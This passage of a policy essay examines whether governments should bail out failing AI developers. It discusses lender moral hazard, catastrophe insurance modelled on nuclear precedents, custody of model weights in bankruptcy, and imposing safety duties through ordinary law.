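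When lenders expect a government rescue, every developer can get cheaper credit for years, but the rescue's conditions bind only the developer that fails. Harsh terms for managers and shareholders won't make credit more expensive as long as lenders expect to be repaid in a rescue.

It is hard to say how much the expectation of a rescue has affected lending so far. West (2026) told the Senate that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centers in the first quarter of 2026, 71 percent more than a year earlier, but lenders would trust those four companies without any hope of a rescue. Weaker borrowers still pay far more to borrow than safe ones, which would not happen if lenders felt sure of a rescue. The effect is probably modest today, but an open promise of help could make it much larger.

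### Whether insurance could make developers more careful

Expected help can also make developers less careful directly, because a company that expects the government to pay for part of a disaster has less reason to prevent one. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls this "charity hazard". For this to happen in AI, a disaster would have to be large enough to force the government to respond, and officials would have to consider the industry too important to lose. Trout thinks AI already meets the first requirement and increasingly meets the second.

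Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes making insurers responsible for some of the cost. An insurer can charge careless developers more, inspect them, or refuse to cover them. But insurance also creates moral hazard, since the developer no longer pays the whole loss. Insurance reduces danger only if the insurer's supervision adds more caution than the coverage removes.

The nuclear industry is the most encouraging precedent. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, US plant operators set up a mutual insurer, which they own, and a body to inspect one another's plants. Operators must belong to the inspection body to buy the mutual's coverage, and their inspection results affect their premiums. Trout would require the leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a similar mutual, and would not let a developer use an insurer it owned alone.

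The plan has limits. Trout concedes that skeptics have a point when they note that nuclear operators already had liability insurance before the Three Mile Island accident. Commercial insurers can cover only about $20 billion in liabilities. Accident insurance also pays nothing to a developer that has lost its customers, and the premiums would add to the expenses of one already short of cash.

A disaster might also bring a public backlash instead of a bailout. Trout notes that the two partly exclude each other, so a developer that fears a backlash has less reason to count on government help. The Three Mile Island accident led to tighter regulation and slower growth for the whole nuclear industry. But a backlash would hurt careful companies too, so the careless one would bear only part of the consequences of its mistake. If a developer just ran out of money, there would be no accident to provoke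 a backlash, so it could still expect help.

### Why a failing developer might still need help

The best safety argument for a rescue is that a disorderly failure could scatter a developer's staff and chips and leave its model weights with someone less careful. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis are reassured that data centers and intellectual property survive a bankruptcy while the founders lose control. But the weights' survival is part of the safety problem, because somebody will own them. The Open Markets Institute would also keep the technology giants from buying failed developers, which may help competition but would leave fewer buyers with the money and staff to secure the weights.

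A developer may become less careful well before it fails. Trout cites studies finding that companies with low profit margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. A developer running out of cash could similarly cut its testing staff months before it files for bankruptcy, and an early rescue might prevent this.

On the other hand, failure removes one company from the race to build stronger models, and the new owner might be more careful. A government can protect the weights without saving the company by paying a custodian to guard them during the bankruptcy, while shareholders and lenders take their losses. Casar's resolution opposes federal aid that sustains an insolvent company's operations, but a custodian's fee probably wouldn't count as such aid. Keeping the staff together would be harder, since someone would have to pay them.

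### Whether lenders would believe a refusal

Trout argues that governments cannot credibly promise never to rescue a critical industry. David Sacks's statements in November 2025 show why lenders might doubt such a promise. Less than three weeks after ruling out a federal bailout, he wrote that a reversal in AI investment "would risk recession" and added, "We can't afford to go backwards", according to The American Prospect. He said he was puzzled that anyone read this as support for a bailout, but a lender could reasonably have found it encouraging.

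Companies can also make it harder for a government to stick to a refusal. Senator Elizabeth Warren suspected that OpenAI was trying to "entangle itself" with the government and the economy so that officials would have to step in, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025).

Voters' anger over past bailouts gives politicians some reason to keep a promise not to rescue companies. A law removing the government's power to lend would be more believable than a resolution, though a frightened Congress could repeal it.

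A refusal can still do some good if lenders only partly believe it. Suppose a lender makes a $100 loan with a 20 percent chance of default and would recover $40 if the borrower went bankrupt. Without a rescue, the lender's expected loss is 20 percent of $60, or $12. The table shows how different expectations of a rescue change that figure.

| What the lender expects after a default | Expected loss on $100 |
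|---|---|
| No rescue | $12.00 |
| A 30 percent chance of a rescue that repays it in full | $8.40 |
| An 80 percent chance of a rescue under published terms that cost it $50 | $10.40 |
| An 80 percent chance of a rescue under published terms that cost it $30 | $7.20 |

Lenders charge less when they expect to lose less. Announcing rescue terms in advance can therefore make them more cautious than leaving them to hope for a rescue, but only if the terms impose large losses on them. A loss of $50 has precedent in past rescues, since Chrysler's creditors lost more than that on some of their loans.

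### Three policies compared

| Test | Firm refusal | Terms published in advance | Bargaining in the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap credit beforehand | Least, if lenders believe it | Depends on how much lenders would lose | Considerable, since lenders can hope for full repayment |
| Chance that officials stick to the policy | Good for one company, poor in an industry-wide crash | Better in a crash, though officials may soften lenders' losses | They have promised nothing |
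| Safety conditions | None | Can begin before a crisis | Whatever officials can win in a few days |
| Control of model weights | Left to the bankruptcy court, unless another law protects them | Custodian and sale rules ready | Depends on how fast officials act |
| Room for political favors | Little open help, but hidden help can continue | Moderate | Greatest |

Publishing terms early, unlike the other two policies, would let the government limit eligibility to developers that had accepted outside testing and bought insurance while they were healthy. Some duties would then apply during the years of fast building. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made a similar trade with the nuclear industry. Operators had to buy private insurance, and the government agreed to cover some liability beyond it. Congress later phased out most of that cover and made the operators insure one another. But an AI developer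 could decline such a trade and still expect a rescue if it thought officials would never let it fail.

Congress should plan for a crash now instead of searching for policies during one, argues Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Congress Should Start Planning for a Potential AI Crash*. But planning for a rescue can make one more likely, because published terms could make it look respectable and lenders would take that into account. The AI Now Institute insists that its own conditions for companies that already receive federal help must not become a reason to give them more.

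If a single developer fails while its rivals and lenders are healthy, refusing a rescue is probably the best policy, provided someone secures its model weights. If much of the industry's debt is failing at once, few lenders will believe that the government will refuse, and published terms that impose heavy losses on lenders look better. Bargaining during the crisis, which is what will happen if Congress does nothing, lets officials respond to events nobody foresaw but does worst on most of the other tests.

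### Passing the same duties as ordinary law

Congress could require testing, audits and incident reports from every frontier developer, healthy or failing, without rescuing any of them. These duties would start at once and continue after any loan was repaid. They would not make borrowing cheaper. If the government later rescued a company, that company would already have these duties, so officials could use their bargaining power to get other terms.

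The main obstacle is political. The Economic Policy Institute cites a poll in which 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans favored keeping existing rules on AI security. Yet in June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat introduced a bill that critics say would stop states from regulating AI. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) reports that more than 130 groups opposed it. President Trump could also veto a safety law. He might be more willing to sign one that came with money to stop a crash, which is probably the strongest practical reason to tie safety duties to a rescue.

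Ordinary law is also weak against a company that is about to fail. A fine does little to deter managers who already expect bankruptcy, and a testing law doesn't decide who may buy the weights. Congress could address part of this problem in advance by requiring every developer to deposit its weights with a custodian and limiting who may receive them. But only new money from the government or a private buyer would keep a failing developer's safety staff at work.
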